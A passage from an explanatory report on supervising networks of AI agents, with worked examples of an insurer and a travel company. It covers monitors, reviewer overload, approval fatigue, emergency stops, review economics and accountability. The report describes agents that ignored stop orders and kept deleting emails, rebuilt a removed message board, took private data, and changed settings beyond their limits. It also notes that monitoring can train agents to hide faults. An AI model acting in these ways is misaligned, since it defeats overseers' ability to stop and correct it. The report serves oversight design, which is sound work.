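The right answer also depends on what "responsible" means. In Who&When, the responsible step is the earliest one where a correction would have led to success, which is step 2 in the ceiling claim. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake. If the insurer had told the payment agent to check each amount against the quote, they would blame step 4. Neither definition settles who is legally responsible, but a company that wants to prevent the next failure should look at both steps.

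Some failures have no single responsible step at all, as when Anthropic's agents together flooded a shared queue with requests.

Attribution can also begin only once the company knows that a run has failed. In the ceiling claim, the company might not look for the error until the customer complained.

### Shared blind spots, stated reasons and private data

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may accept their mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so using a different model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anderson recommends that monitors always use a different model, ideally from a different family. Where possible, the insurer can also give the monitor separate evidence, such as the original repair quote.

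Reid and colleagues consider an agent's stated reasoning one of the best sources of evidence, because models use this text to work through problems and can't solve some tasks without writing certain steps down. The reasoning still may not show the real cause of an agent's actions, so a reviewer can use it to decide where to look, then check the tool results and payment records to see what happened.

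Monitoring can make the reasoning less useful if agents learn from the monitor's scores. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a reward, adding another model to watch for it may teach agents to hide it better. This risk mostly affects companies that train models, but the insurer could create a similar problem if it automatically rewrote its agents' instructions to reduce alarms. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep monitoring scores out of training.

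Complete traces also bring together private data from many systems. The trace of the ceiling claim might include the customer's address, bank details and photos of their home. Leaving out what agents received would protect the customer, but including it nearly doubled step accuracy in Chen and colleagues' study. Reid and colleagues describe a way for agents to work with placeholders while a trusted program holds the real values. The insurer can also use placeholders in its traces, such as "account A" for a bank account number. An investigator could still see that two claims were paid into the same account, and only a few employees would have access to the number.

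Ordinary software should make these replacements. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries, despite instructions to protect it. Newer models may do better, but a program that replaces every entry in the bank account field doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The program can still miss an account number in a customer's letter, so the company should also restrict who can read traces and delete them when it no longer needs them.

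### How much of the record to read

Having a strong model read every trace is expensive for a company with many agents, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such models can be unreliable on long traces. The company can instead read a random sample, or have a cheap model screen every trace and pass suspicious ones to the strong model.

Suppose the insurer handles 2,000 claims a month, 20 of which contain a serious error. Each trace has 60,000 tokens. A strong model costs $5 per million tokens, or $0.30 a trace. It takes a minute to read each trace and finds 90% of the serious errors in the traces it reads. A small model costs $0.015 a trace and takes five seconds. It flags 80% of the claims with serious errors and 5% of the others.

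| Method | Monthly cost | Serious errors found | Delay before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model reads everything | $600 | 18 | One minute for every claim |
| Strong model reads a random 10% after payment | $60 | 1.8 on average | None |
| Small model screens everything, strong model reads what it flags | $64.50 | 14.4 on average | Five seconds, plus a minute for about 115 claims |

Screening costs almost the same as sampling but finds eight times as many errors, and it can find them before the insurer pays the claim. Reading everything finds between three and four more errors than screening for an extra $535.50, or about $150 per error. The insurer may well consider that worth paying, and a customer waiting for a claim payment won't notice a minute's delay. A company with millions of short customer chats would have more reason to screen first. These figures exclude the cost of the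 people who handle the alerts.

Sampling is still useful for checking the screen. In this example, the small model passes 1,885 claims, four of which contain serious errors. Having the strong model read a random 5% of them would cost about $28 a month but find a missed error only once every five or six months. Adding traces with planted errors would show much sooner what the small model overlooks. The insurer could also skip the screen for its largest claims and have the strong model read them all before payment.

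## Where should people approve, review or stop agents?

People should approve an action in advance if it is hard to undo and could cause a large loss, provided such actions are rare enough for someone to consider each one properly. They can review small, reversible actions afterwards. Fixed limits must control anything that happens too fast for a person to follow. Asking people to approve every action gives little protection, because many soon approve requests without reading them. Someone must also be able to stop all the agents at once without leaving their work in a dangerous state.

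### Four ways to oversee an agent

The table shows how the insurer with three claims agents might use each form of oversight.

| Form | Suits actions that are | Insurer's example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Very fast, very frequent or never acceptable | The payment system refuses any transfer above $20,000 | Covers only dangers the insurer has foreseen |
| Approval before an action | Costly, hard to undo and fairly rare | A manager approves each payment above $5,000 | Causes delay and can become routine |
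| Supervision with power to interrupt | Slow enough to follow, with harm that builds up gradually | An employee watches the agents after a storm and can pause them | Comes too late if the harm takes seconds |
| Review afterwards | Cheap to correct | Staff check a sample of small claims every week | The mistake has already happened |

Speed matters most for supervision. Before a supervisor can stop a faulty agent, the company loses roughly

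loss per action × actions per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop it

If an agent issues a wrong $200 refund every minute, and an employee takes ten minutes to notice and another minute to stop it, the company loses $2,200. At one refund per second, the company loses $132,000 in the same time, so it also needs a limit in the payment system.

A person can edit an agent's action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the details or adds information before the action goes ahead. People can also approve a whole plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. These developers planned the work with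 the agent before it started, as well as setting limits, watching agents work and reviewing the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Companies seem to keep people involved at chosen points. The OECD working paper *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many used checkpoints, set in advance, where an agent must stop until a person has reviewed or approved its work. The organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks where someone could verify the outcome and where errors were reversible or had limited consequences. The OECD calls the study an illustrative snapshot. The sample is small and self-selected, and organisations with careless arrangements may have been less willing to discuss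 them.

### When agents outrun their reviewers

Oversight saturation is the state in which agents act faster than the people responsible can meaningfully review. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% (100) are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900. Each day it raises

100 × 0.95 + 99,900 × 0.02 ≈ 2,093 alerts

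Only 95 of these alerts, or one in 22, are real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 174 hours, a full day's work for 22 reviewers. If the agents also run at weekends, the company has to employ about 31 reviewers.

The second column of figures shows the results with a lower false alarm rate of 0.1%. A monitor that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more harmful actions, so the last column is for a monitor that catches only 80% of them.

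| Each day | 2% false alarms, 95% caught | 0.1% false alarms, 95% caught | 0.1% false alarms, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,093 | 195 | 180 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 49% | 44% |
| Review time | 174 hours | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful actions the monitor misses | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose the company has only five reviewers. With the first monitor, they can read 480 alerts a day, and if they pick these at random they will find about 22 of the 95 harmful actions. With the last monitor, two reviewers can read every alert and could find all 80. Reviewers can therefore find more than three times as many harmful actions with the monitor that misses more, because they have time to read what it flags.

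The five reviewers could also try to read all 2,093 alerts, which would leave 69 seconds for each. The company might not notice that the reviews were rushed, since the queue would be empty every evening. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can become overloaded long before a failure gets through. They advise companies to limit the number of reviews per person and to track how long each review takes and how often reviewers disagree with the agents. If the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

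An attacker could also overload reviewers deliberately. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How carefully do people read requests?

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they read about it. Evidence from coding agents suggests that they often don't.

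According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the research firm running the test replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

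Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a real database. Fatigue may partly explain the decline over long sessions, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Even so, at a rate of 13.6%, the 22 reviewers in the calculation would stop only 13 of the 95 harmful actions.

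People did better in a shorter test with clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Some of the seven were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed, so the 60% doesn't measure how often people caught dangerous actions.

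Another group in Yan's study first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison was not fully random, because Yan assigned some later participants only to this group. The results still show that an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, so a company that wants a limit needs to choose "never" or set an amount.

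An approval request should also explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. Of these cases, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it may allow any code inside the script to run. The insurer's payment agent should therefore ask the manager for permission to "pay $6,400 to an account added today" instead of showing a line of code.

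People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

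Some developers say they pay less attention to agents' permission requests than they used to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee could not tell what an agent's sub-agents were doing or what instructions they had, which makes it hard to know when to interrupt them.

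### Should a person approve every consequential decision?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that human oversight often fails, but want to redesign it rather than give it up. They argue that people have to judge some actions as they happen because developers can't test every sequence of actions an agent might take. They also warn that people who oversee agents can get worse at it, because they lose the skills they need to spot mistakes when they stop doing the work themselves. They suggest giving reviewers related actions in one batch and having them write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and they say the person approving an action should not benefit from it.

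Critics of frequent approval think it mainly teaches people to click "yes". *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. The first has time to read each request, while the second may approve a malicious action after 300 routine ones. A system that asks for more approvals can therefore be less safe. *How Agents Ask for Permission (2026)* found that the only alternative many commercial agents offer is a model that reviews actions automatically, and users may have little or no control over it.

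Supporters of human approval can reply that it works worst when people are frequently asked about small technical steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of its permission requests. They may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they have found a danger, but they do seem to read the plans. Auto mode also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If every agent in a company relies on the same automated check, an attacker who finds a command it misses can use that command on all of them.

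Critics can answer that limiting approval to serious decisions doesn't guarantee attention either. A manager who has approved 999 correct payments has little reason to expect the thousandth to be wrong. There may also be too many serious decisions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, agents taking 100,000 actions a day would take 800 irreversible ones, and approving each in five minutes would occupy more than eight people. (A model made the estimate, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so another company's share could be very different.)

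The evidence favours the critics on frequent approvals. There is much less evidence on rare, important ones, but the two sides give similar advice about them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues want software to handle checks that don't need judgement. If about ten payments a day exceed $5,000, the insurer could follow both recommendations by requiring approval only for those payments and letting software enforce its rules on the rest.

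The insurer can then test whether the approvals work by planting errors, as both Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Suppose it adds 20 wrong payments to the manager's queue over a month and blocks them in the payment system so that none can go out. The checkpoint is useful if the manager catches 19 of them, but if the manager catches only five, the insurer has to change the request, reduce the workload or use another control. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers some of the same cases with plenty of time, to find out whether they missed errors because they were busy or because they couldn't recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

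### An agent as a teammate

A company can start with frequent approvals and give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had a great deal of freedom from the start. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, followed its use in more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months and interviewed 17 people. The agent could join chats, comment on documents, report software bugs and schedule meetings, often without being asked.

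Some people found the agent very useful. It once recovered a design document buried in a chat for a month, and a team leader then approved the design. But it also mistook differences between drafts for errors, and one morning its comments interrupted many developers' work. Elsewhere, it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

One interviewee described a "bystander effect". When the agent responded to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem, and nobody did. A reviewing agent could have the same effect on oversight if employees assume it has checked the work. The company can prevent this by making one person responsible for each alert. Another interviewee compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do, so the company should also decide whose instructions the agent follows.

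The study also shows why a company should not assume it can undo an agent's actions. When the agent made a series of edits to a shared document, people had no easy way to separate its changes from everyone else's and undo them. Before the insurer relies on reviewing the agents' work afterwards, it should have an employee try to undo a batch of their changes and time how long it takes.

Interviewees thought an agent should earn its freedom as a new employee does, by doing easy tasks well first. One team kept its agent inside the team's own chats, where people could correct its mistakes. However, the agent was very good at some tasks and very bad at others, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. The insurer could therefore extend its agents' freedom separately for each kind of claim. For example, after 300 correct proposals in a row for broken windows, it might let the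 agents pay those claims without approval if they are under $500, while people still check every claim for water damage.

These interviews come from one company. Some of the paper's authors developed the agent, but the interviewers did not. The interviews show what kinds of problems can occur but not how often.

### Stopping a whole network

A company must be able to stop agents even if they ignore an instruction to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. In Qadri and colleagues' study, a team leader told an agent to stop talking in a channel, and it replied privately that it would prefer to get such feedback in private. The company therefore needs a stop control both in the software that runs the agents and in the systems the agents use.

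Suppose the insurer discovers that its agents are paying forged claims. Stopping the payment agent is not enough if the orchestrator can start another. A working stop has four steps:

1. The insurer closes the queue of new claims and prevents agents from starting other agents.
2. It cancels the agents' credentials, so that the payment system and customer database refuse their requests. This also restrains any agent the insurer has overlooked.
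3. It halts the orchestrator and every sub-agent below it, then checks the login records for any that are still active.
4. It finds all half-finished work and decides whether to complete it, reverse it or leave it for a person.

An agent might be stopped after sending a payment but before recording it. If staff then rely on the record, they will pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the insurer can give each payment a unique number before sending it and have the payment system reject any number it has already used. The insurer can also hold letters to customers until the payment system confirms the transfer, so that customers aren't told about payments that didn't go through.

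Cancelling credentials immediately can cause problems, for example if an agent is halfway through moving records between two databases. The insurer needs both a pause, which lets each agent finish its current step, and an emergency stop, which cuts off access at once. A pause is suitable when the agents are confused or overloaded. If they are sending money to a fraudster, the insurer should use the emergency stop and repair the records later.

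A network that takes 100,000 actions a day takes about 70 a minute, so a ten-minute delay in stopping it lets through about 700 more. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need the authority to stop agents, cancel their access, undo actions that haven't yet taken effect and switch to manual work. A reviewer who first has to find a director may lose ten minutes doing so. The insurer can practise in its sandbox by stopping the agents at a random moment, then measuring how long they kept acting and how many claims were left in an unclear state.

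Staff also have to be able to take over when the agents are stopped. If the agents normally handle 2,000 claims a month, stopping them leaves about 95 each working day for people to process, and managers may hesitate to stop them if nobody remembers how to process a claim. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

Before restarting the agents, the insurer has to find out what went wrong and remove any files or messages the agents could use to resume the same behaviour. This may not be enough if the cause remains. OpenAI's agents, for example, replaced their lost message board within days.

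## How much oversight is worth paying for?

Oversight pays for itself when it prevents more loss than it costs. Reviewing everything can cost as much as it saves, so for many companies people will review only the few cases most likely to go badly, while software stops the agents if the same mistake keeps appearing. Companies have published very little about the financial return on their oversight, so managers have to calculate it from their own company's figures.

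### The value of one case

A company can estimate what its agents are worth with a subtraction:

net value per case = benefit − computing cost − review cost − expected loss

The expected loss is the chance of an error that nobody catches, multiplied by the cost of such an error.

Suppose a travel company's agents handle 10,000 booking changes a month. Each change saves $4 of staff time and uses $0.40 of computing. The agents get 0.5% of changes wrong, and each error costs $500 on average, so without review the expected loss from errors is $2.50 per change. Reviewing a change costs $2, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the changes they see. The riskiest 10% of changes, such as group bookings and trips with several airlines, contain 70% of the errors.

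| Changes reviewed | Benefit | Computing | Review | Expected loss | Net value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $0.40 | $0.00 | $2.50 | $1.10 |
| All | $4.00 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| Riskiest 10% | $4.00 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $1.10 | $2.30 |

Reviewing every change prevents 40 errors a month, which saves $20,000, but the reviews also cost $20,000. Reviewing only the riskiest changes prevents 28 errors, which saves $14,000, and costs $2,000. The company earns $23,000 a month this way, compared with $11,000 if it reviews everything or nothing.

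### Which cases deserve a review

A review is worth its price if

chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the review

With the travel company's figures, a review pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. The agents' average error rate is also 0.5%, so reviewing everything and reviewing nothing cost the same overall. Each $2 review saves an average of $14 among the riskiest changes, where the error rate is 3.5%, but only $0.67 among the rest, where it is about 0.17%.

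The cost of an error matters as much as its likelihood. A 0.2% chance of a mistake on a $10,000 group booking justifies a review, which saves $16 on average, but a 2% chance of a $50 mistake doesn't, because the review would save only $0.80.

The advantage of targeted review depends on how well the company can identify risky cases. If the selected 10% of changes contained only 10% of the errors, the net value would fall from $2.30 to $1.10 per change, the same as with no review. The reviewers also have to be attentive. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the travel company's reviewers caught errors at that rate, reviewing everything would lose $0.56 per change, and targeted review would earn $1.14, only $0.04 more than no review.

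A pilot may leave the error rate very uncertain. If the company checks 1,000 changes and finds five errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.17%. Across that range, the result without review varies from a profit of $2.79 per change to a loss of $2.23. With targeted review, the profit varies from $3.04 to $0.83 per change, provided that the riskiest 10% of changes still contain 70% of the errors. Targeted review is therefore a reasonable choice even before the company knows its error rate precisely.

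### One mistake repeated thousands of times

So far the example has assumed that errors occur separately. Now suppose an airline changes the way it writes dates, and the agents start to read 4 May as 5 April. They book 5,000 wrong tickets before travellers begin to complain. At $500 each, this correlated failure costs $2.5 million. If it happens once in two years, during which the agents handle 240,000 changes, it adds an average of

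$2,500,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ $10.42 per change

Every option now loses money. Targeted review goes from a profit of $2.30 per change to a loss of $8.12, and the other two options lose $9.32. These figures assume that reviewers miss the failure because each wrong booking looks normal. Even if the company reviewed every change and caught 80% of these errors too, it would lose $0.98 per change.

A circuit breaker that halts the agents after 100 wrong bookings limits the loss to $50,000, or about $0.21 per change. Targeted review then earns $2.09 per change. The breaker saves about $102,000 a month on average, so the company can afford some false alarms. If the breaker wrongly stopped the agents one day a week, and the company lost all of those days' bookings, the false alarms would cost about $40,000 a year.

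The breaker needs a way to detect wrong bookings. If the date problem affects only simple trips and the company reviews only complicated ones, reviewers won't see it. The company could also review a random 5% of simple trips. This costs $900 a month and prevents only about $300 of ordinary errors, so a manager looking for savings might cancel it. But during the date failure, reviewers would find a third wrong booking after about 75 bookings on average. Three such errors in one day would otherwise be extremely rare, so the breaker could safely use them as its signal if the reviews take place soon after the bookings.

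### Why the average misleads

The date failure's cost of $10.42 per change is an average. The failure costs nothing in nearly every month and $2.5 million in the month it occurs. If such failures occur at random, once every two years on average, the company has a 61% chance of getting through its first year without one. It would then report a $276,000 profit from targeted review, and its records would contain no evidence that it needed a circuit breaker. A single failure would wipe out nine years of that profit, and a small company might go bankrupt before it could earn the money back.

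The average also depends on how often the failure happens, which the company can't measure well from a few years of records. Without a breaker, targeted review makes a small profit if the failure happens once in ten years and a large loss if it happens once in five. The case for the breaker is less sensitive to this guess. Even if the failure happened only once in 20 years, the breaker would save an average of $122,500 a year.

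A manager should therefore use the average to decide how many ordinary cases to review, and set a separate limit on how much the company could lose before something stops the agents. The manager can set that limit without estimating how often the failure will happen.

### When someone else pays for the mistake

The travel company might bear only part of the $500. Suppose it refunds a $50 fee for each wrong ticket, and the traveller pays the other $450 for a new flight. The company then earns $3.35 per change without review and $3.29 with targeted review. Cancelling the reviews would earn it an extra $600 a month and cost its customers $12,600.

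Even a careful manager who puts only the company's own costs into the formula will get the wrong answer for everyone else. With these figures, targeted review loses money for the company if it bears less than about $71 of each $500 error. Complaints and lost customers can raise the company's share, but only if travellers find the mistake and know who made it.

Very large losses weaken the incentive further. A company with $1 million in assets can't pay for a $2.5 million failure, so a circuit breaker that prevents one also protects other people's money. The harm can also fall on an organisation that never dealt with the company. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI would have had to pay for better monitoring, but the agents took private data from Hugging Face.

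To see the full value of oversight, a company can do the calculation twice, once with only its own losses and once with everyone's. If the two results justify different amounts of review, the difference shows how much the company is relying on others to bear the losses from its mistakes.

### What companies have reported

More companies are scaling AI, but the share attributing profit to it has barely changed. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey of 1,719 people, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 44% worked at organisations that were scaling AI, up from 38% a year earlier. The share attributing at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as the year before. That share includes any profit effect, however small, so the effect could have grown at companies that already had one. But the share attributing at least 5% of operating profit to AI also stayed at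 about 6%.

These figures are respondents' own estimates, and they cover all uses of AI, so they don't show how much companies earn from agents, let alone from teams of agents. They still suggest that companies should be careful when estimating the "benefit" term in the formula. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but saved time raises profit only if the company uses it. If the travel company's agents save six minutes of an employee's time, worth $4, but the company neither handles more bookings nor pays for fewer hours, the agents have added nothing to its profit.

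Individual companies give more detail, but few give a complete account. Freeport-McMoRan, the mining company that uses agents for invoicing, sets targets for each process it gives them. Lazzaro reports that the company was introducing agents in around ten areas and planned to extend the invoicing to other products. But an outsider can't calculate the net value of the savings it reported without knowing the error rate and the cost of checking. If the agents had undercharged customers by 0.1% on the first $500 million of invoices, and the company never recovered the money, it would have lost $500,000.

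Adobe used agents to redesign a help desk for more than 30,000 employees. One of its executives told Lazzaro that the company looks beyond time saved to results such as whether an agent helped staff sell faster. This is a better measure of benefit than the number of tickets closed, but Adobe sells products that include agents, so it has a reason to present its experience favourably.

According to VentureBeat, an AI agent at the laboratory equipment maker Agilent changed a configuration setting when the company had no check on the agent's limits. The change caused problems immediately, but Agilent detected them quickly because it logs all of its agents' inputs and outputs. It also requires human approval for bigger decisions. Agilent's chief information officer described this at an event presented by SAP, which sells agent software, and didn't estimate the loss that the logs prevented.

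### Forecasts of cancelled projects

Two widely quoted figures about failed agent projects are forecasts from the research and advisory firm Gartner. Gartner (2025) predicted in June of that year that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

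The first forecast counts projects and the second counts companies. A company that runs 20 projects and withdraws one agent after an accident therefore counts fully towards the second figure but hardly affects the first. Gartner didn't explain in its 2026 announcement how it reached its estimate, and it sells advice on the problems it predicts. Neither figure is evidence that 40% of projects or companies have already failed.

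Cancelling a project can also save money, if the agent's net value is negative. Salesforce dropped most of its internal agents because it had tried too much at once, one of its executives told Lazzaro. A company can make such decisions easier by agreeing before the pilot on the net value an agent must reach and a date for checking it.

### What happens as computing gets cheaper

AI is becoming cheaper very quickly, while an hour of a reviewer's time is not. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They calculated the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less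 than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

If the travel company's computing costs fell at the same rate and it continued to review the riskiest 10% of changes, its costs would develop like this:

| Cost per change | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.40 | $0.03 | $0.002 |
| Human review | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Review as a share of both | 33% | 87% | 99% |

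The rate at which AI prices fall is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a given score, and that two years later the fall has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what companies pay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. But even a threefold fall would raise review's share of the total cost to 60% after one year.

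The company's computing bill may not fall if its agents do more. Tinkoff and colleagues report that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen, and about a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. If the travel company replaced its single agent with a team that used 13 times as many tokens, it would still pay $0.40 per change after a year. The team would need to prevent errors or save staff time to justify that cost.

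Companies still need to review agents' work when prices fall, because a cheaper model with the same score may still make the same mistakes. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but even the best fall short on some office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

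Once computing costs $0.03 per change, making it free would save the travel company almost nothing. Review would still cost $0.20 per change, and the errors that get through would cost $1.10. The company could therefore spend some of its savings on a model that better identifies risky bookings. If the riskiest 10% then contained 90% of the errors instead of 70%, the company would gain $0.40 per change, as much as free computing would save at today's price. The small screening model in the insurer's example cost $0.015 per trace, so even a fairly expensive screen could pay for itself.

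### Does oversight slow companies down?

Managers who want to use agents quickly often see oversight as an obstacle, and excessive oversight can be one. Gartner argues that companies which apply the same strict controls to every agent slow down simple projects and push employees to build their own tools without approval. MIT Sloan, reporting on research into how companies manage agents, also warns that too much supervision can cancel the benefits of autonomy. These are expert judgements, and neither source measures how much time or money companies lose. Experiments provide some direct evidence, such as the 14 points of task success that strong models lost under CaMeL's protection. Based on the travel company's figures, reviewing every change would also use up all the money it saved.

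The opposite claim is that oversight lets companies use agents for more work. One reason is that a company can accept a risk more easily when it knows the most it could lose. Suppose the travel company is willing to lose at most $100,000 in a single failure, which is the loss from 200 wrong tickets. If a failure could go unnoticed for two weeks, the company can let its agents handle only 200 changes every two weeks. With a reliable circuit breaker that stops the agents after 100 wrong tickets, it can let them handle all 10,000 of its monthly changes.

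Companies' behaviour is consistent with this. The organisations in the OECD's interviews all kept limits on their agents, yet the use of agents was expanding. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examined reports that 31 organisations had submitted under an international code of conduct for advanced AI. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the agents' tools, data and connections. Most were therefore building or deploying agents without having described an assessment that could reveal problems between agents. Companies are keeping some oversight as they use agents more widely, but it may not be the kind that a team of agents needs.

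McKinsey's survey also offers some support. The 6% of respondents who reported a large profit effect were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check AI's output and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. In most business functions, they were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents. However, this group was only 92 people, and the profits could have led to the oversight. Companies that earn more from AI use more agents, so they have more to supervise and more money to do it with. The group was also far more likely to have fundamentally redesigned its work around AI, which may explain both the profits and the checks.

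Neither side has evidence from similar teams that received different amounts of oversight. The obstacles companies face also have several causes. Gartner's *Multiagent Systems* lists unpredictable costs, doubts about reliability and immature standards for communication between agents. Oversight could reduce the doubts about reliability but add to the costs.

The two claims are easier to reconcile when applied to particular controls. A $2 review of a simple booking slows the work and prevents little loss, while a circuit breaker hardly affects normal work and makes a much larger volume of work acceptable. Gartner similarly recommends limited access, logs and basic tests for an agent that can only read documents. For one that acts without approval, it also recommends continuous monitoring, a way to reverse the agent's actions quickly and a circuit breaker.

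A company can test the competing views on its own work. The travel company could randomly assign half of its branches to use targeted review while the other half review every change, with the same circuit breaker in both groups. After three months, it could compare the number of changes each group gave to agents, the waiting times and the net value per change. If the branches with targeted review handled more work without larger losses, the extra reviews were slowing the other branches down. The circuit breaker would need separate tests with planted failures, because an event that happens once in two years probably wouldn't occur during a three-month trial.

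## Who answers when agents cause harm, inside one company or between several?

The company that runs an agent has to answer for what the agent does, because punishing the agent achieves little. Inside one company, this mostly means naming the responsible people in advance. When agents from several companies deal with each other, no company can see or stop all of them, so the companies also need contracts, shared records and a way to check which company runs each agent. Official guidance covers single agents better than agents that interact.

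### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers according to the rules that all the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, which they may write together or a platform owner may set, as in an online marketplace. In an *open environment*, agents interact on the internet without a common authority.

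| | One organisation governs all | Several share agreed rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a failure? | The organisation, if it keeps full records | Each sees its own side, and a platform's owner may see patterns across all of them | Each sees its own side and may not know who runs the other agent |
| Who can prevent it? | The organisation, through every agent's permissions | Each limits its own agents, and the rules can require certain formats and conduct | Each can only limit its own agents and choose whom they deal with |
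| Who can stop it? | The organisation can halt every agent | Each halts its own, and the platform's owner may suspend others | Each halts its own, and nobody can halt them all |
| Who can repair it? | The organisation, where the action is reversible | The parties, through cancellation periods and dispute procedures | The other side, if the victim can find it and it cooperates or a court compels it |

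A division or team counts as an organisation here if it governs its own agents. Two departments in the same company may therefore need to agree on rules for their agents.

### One purchase in each tier

Reid and colleagues describe a company whose agent negotiates to buy server hardware. A manager authorises it to spend up to $20,000, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The negotiation takes several days, and the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Suppose the buyer is a hotel group and the price is $16,000.

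If the seller's agent belongs to the group's own IT warehouse, the group has all the records and can cancel the order itself. The group loses some staff time. It can also prevent a repeat on its own by having its ordering system check the limit at the moment of purchase.

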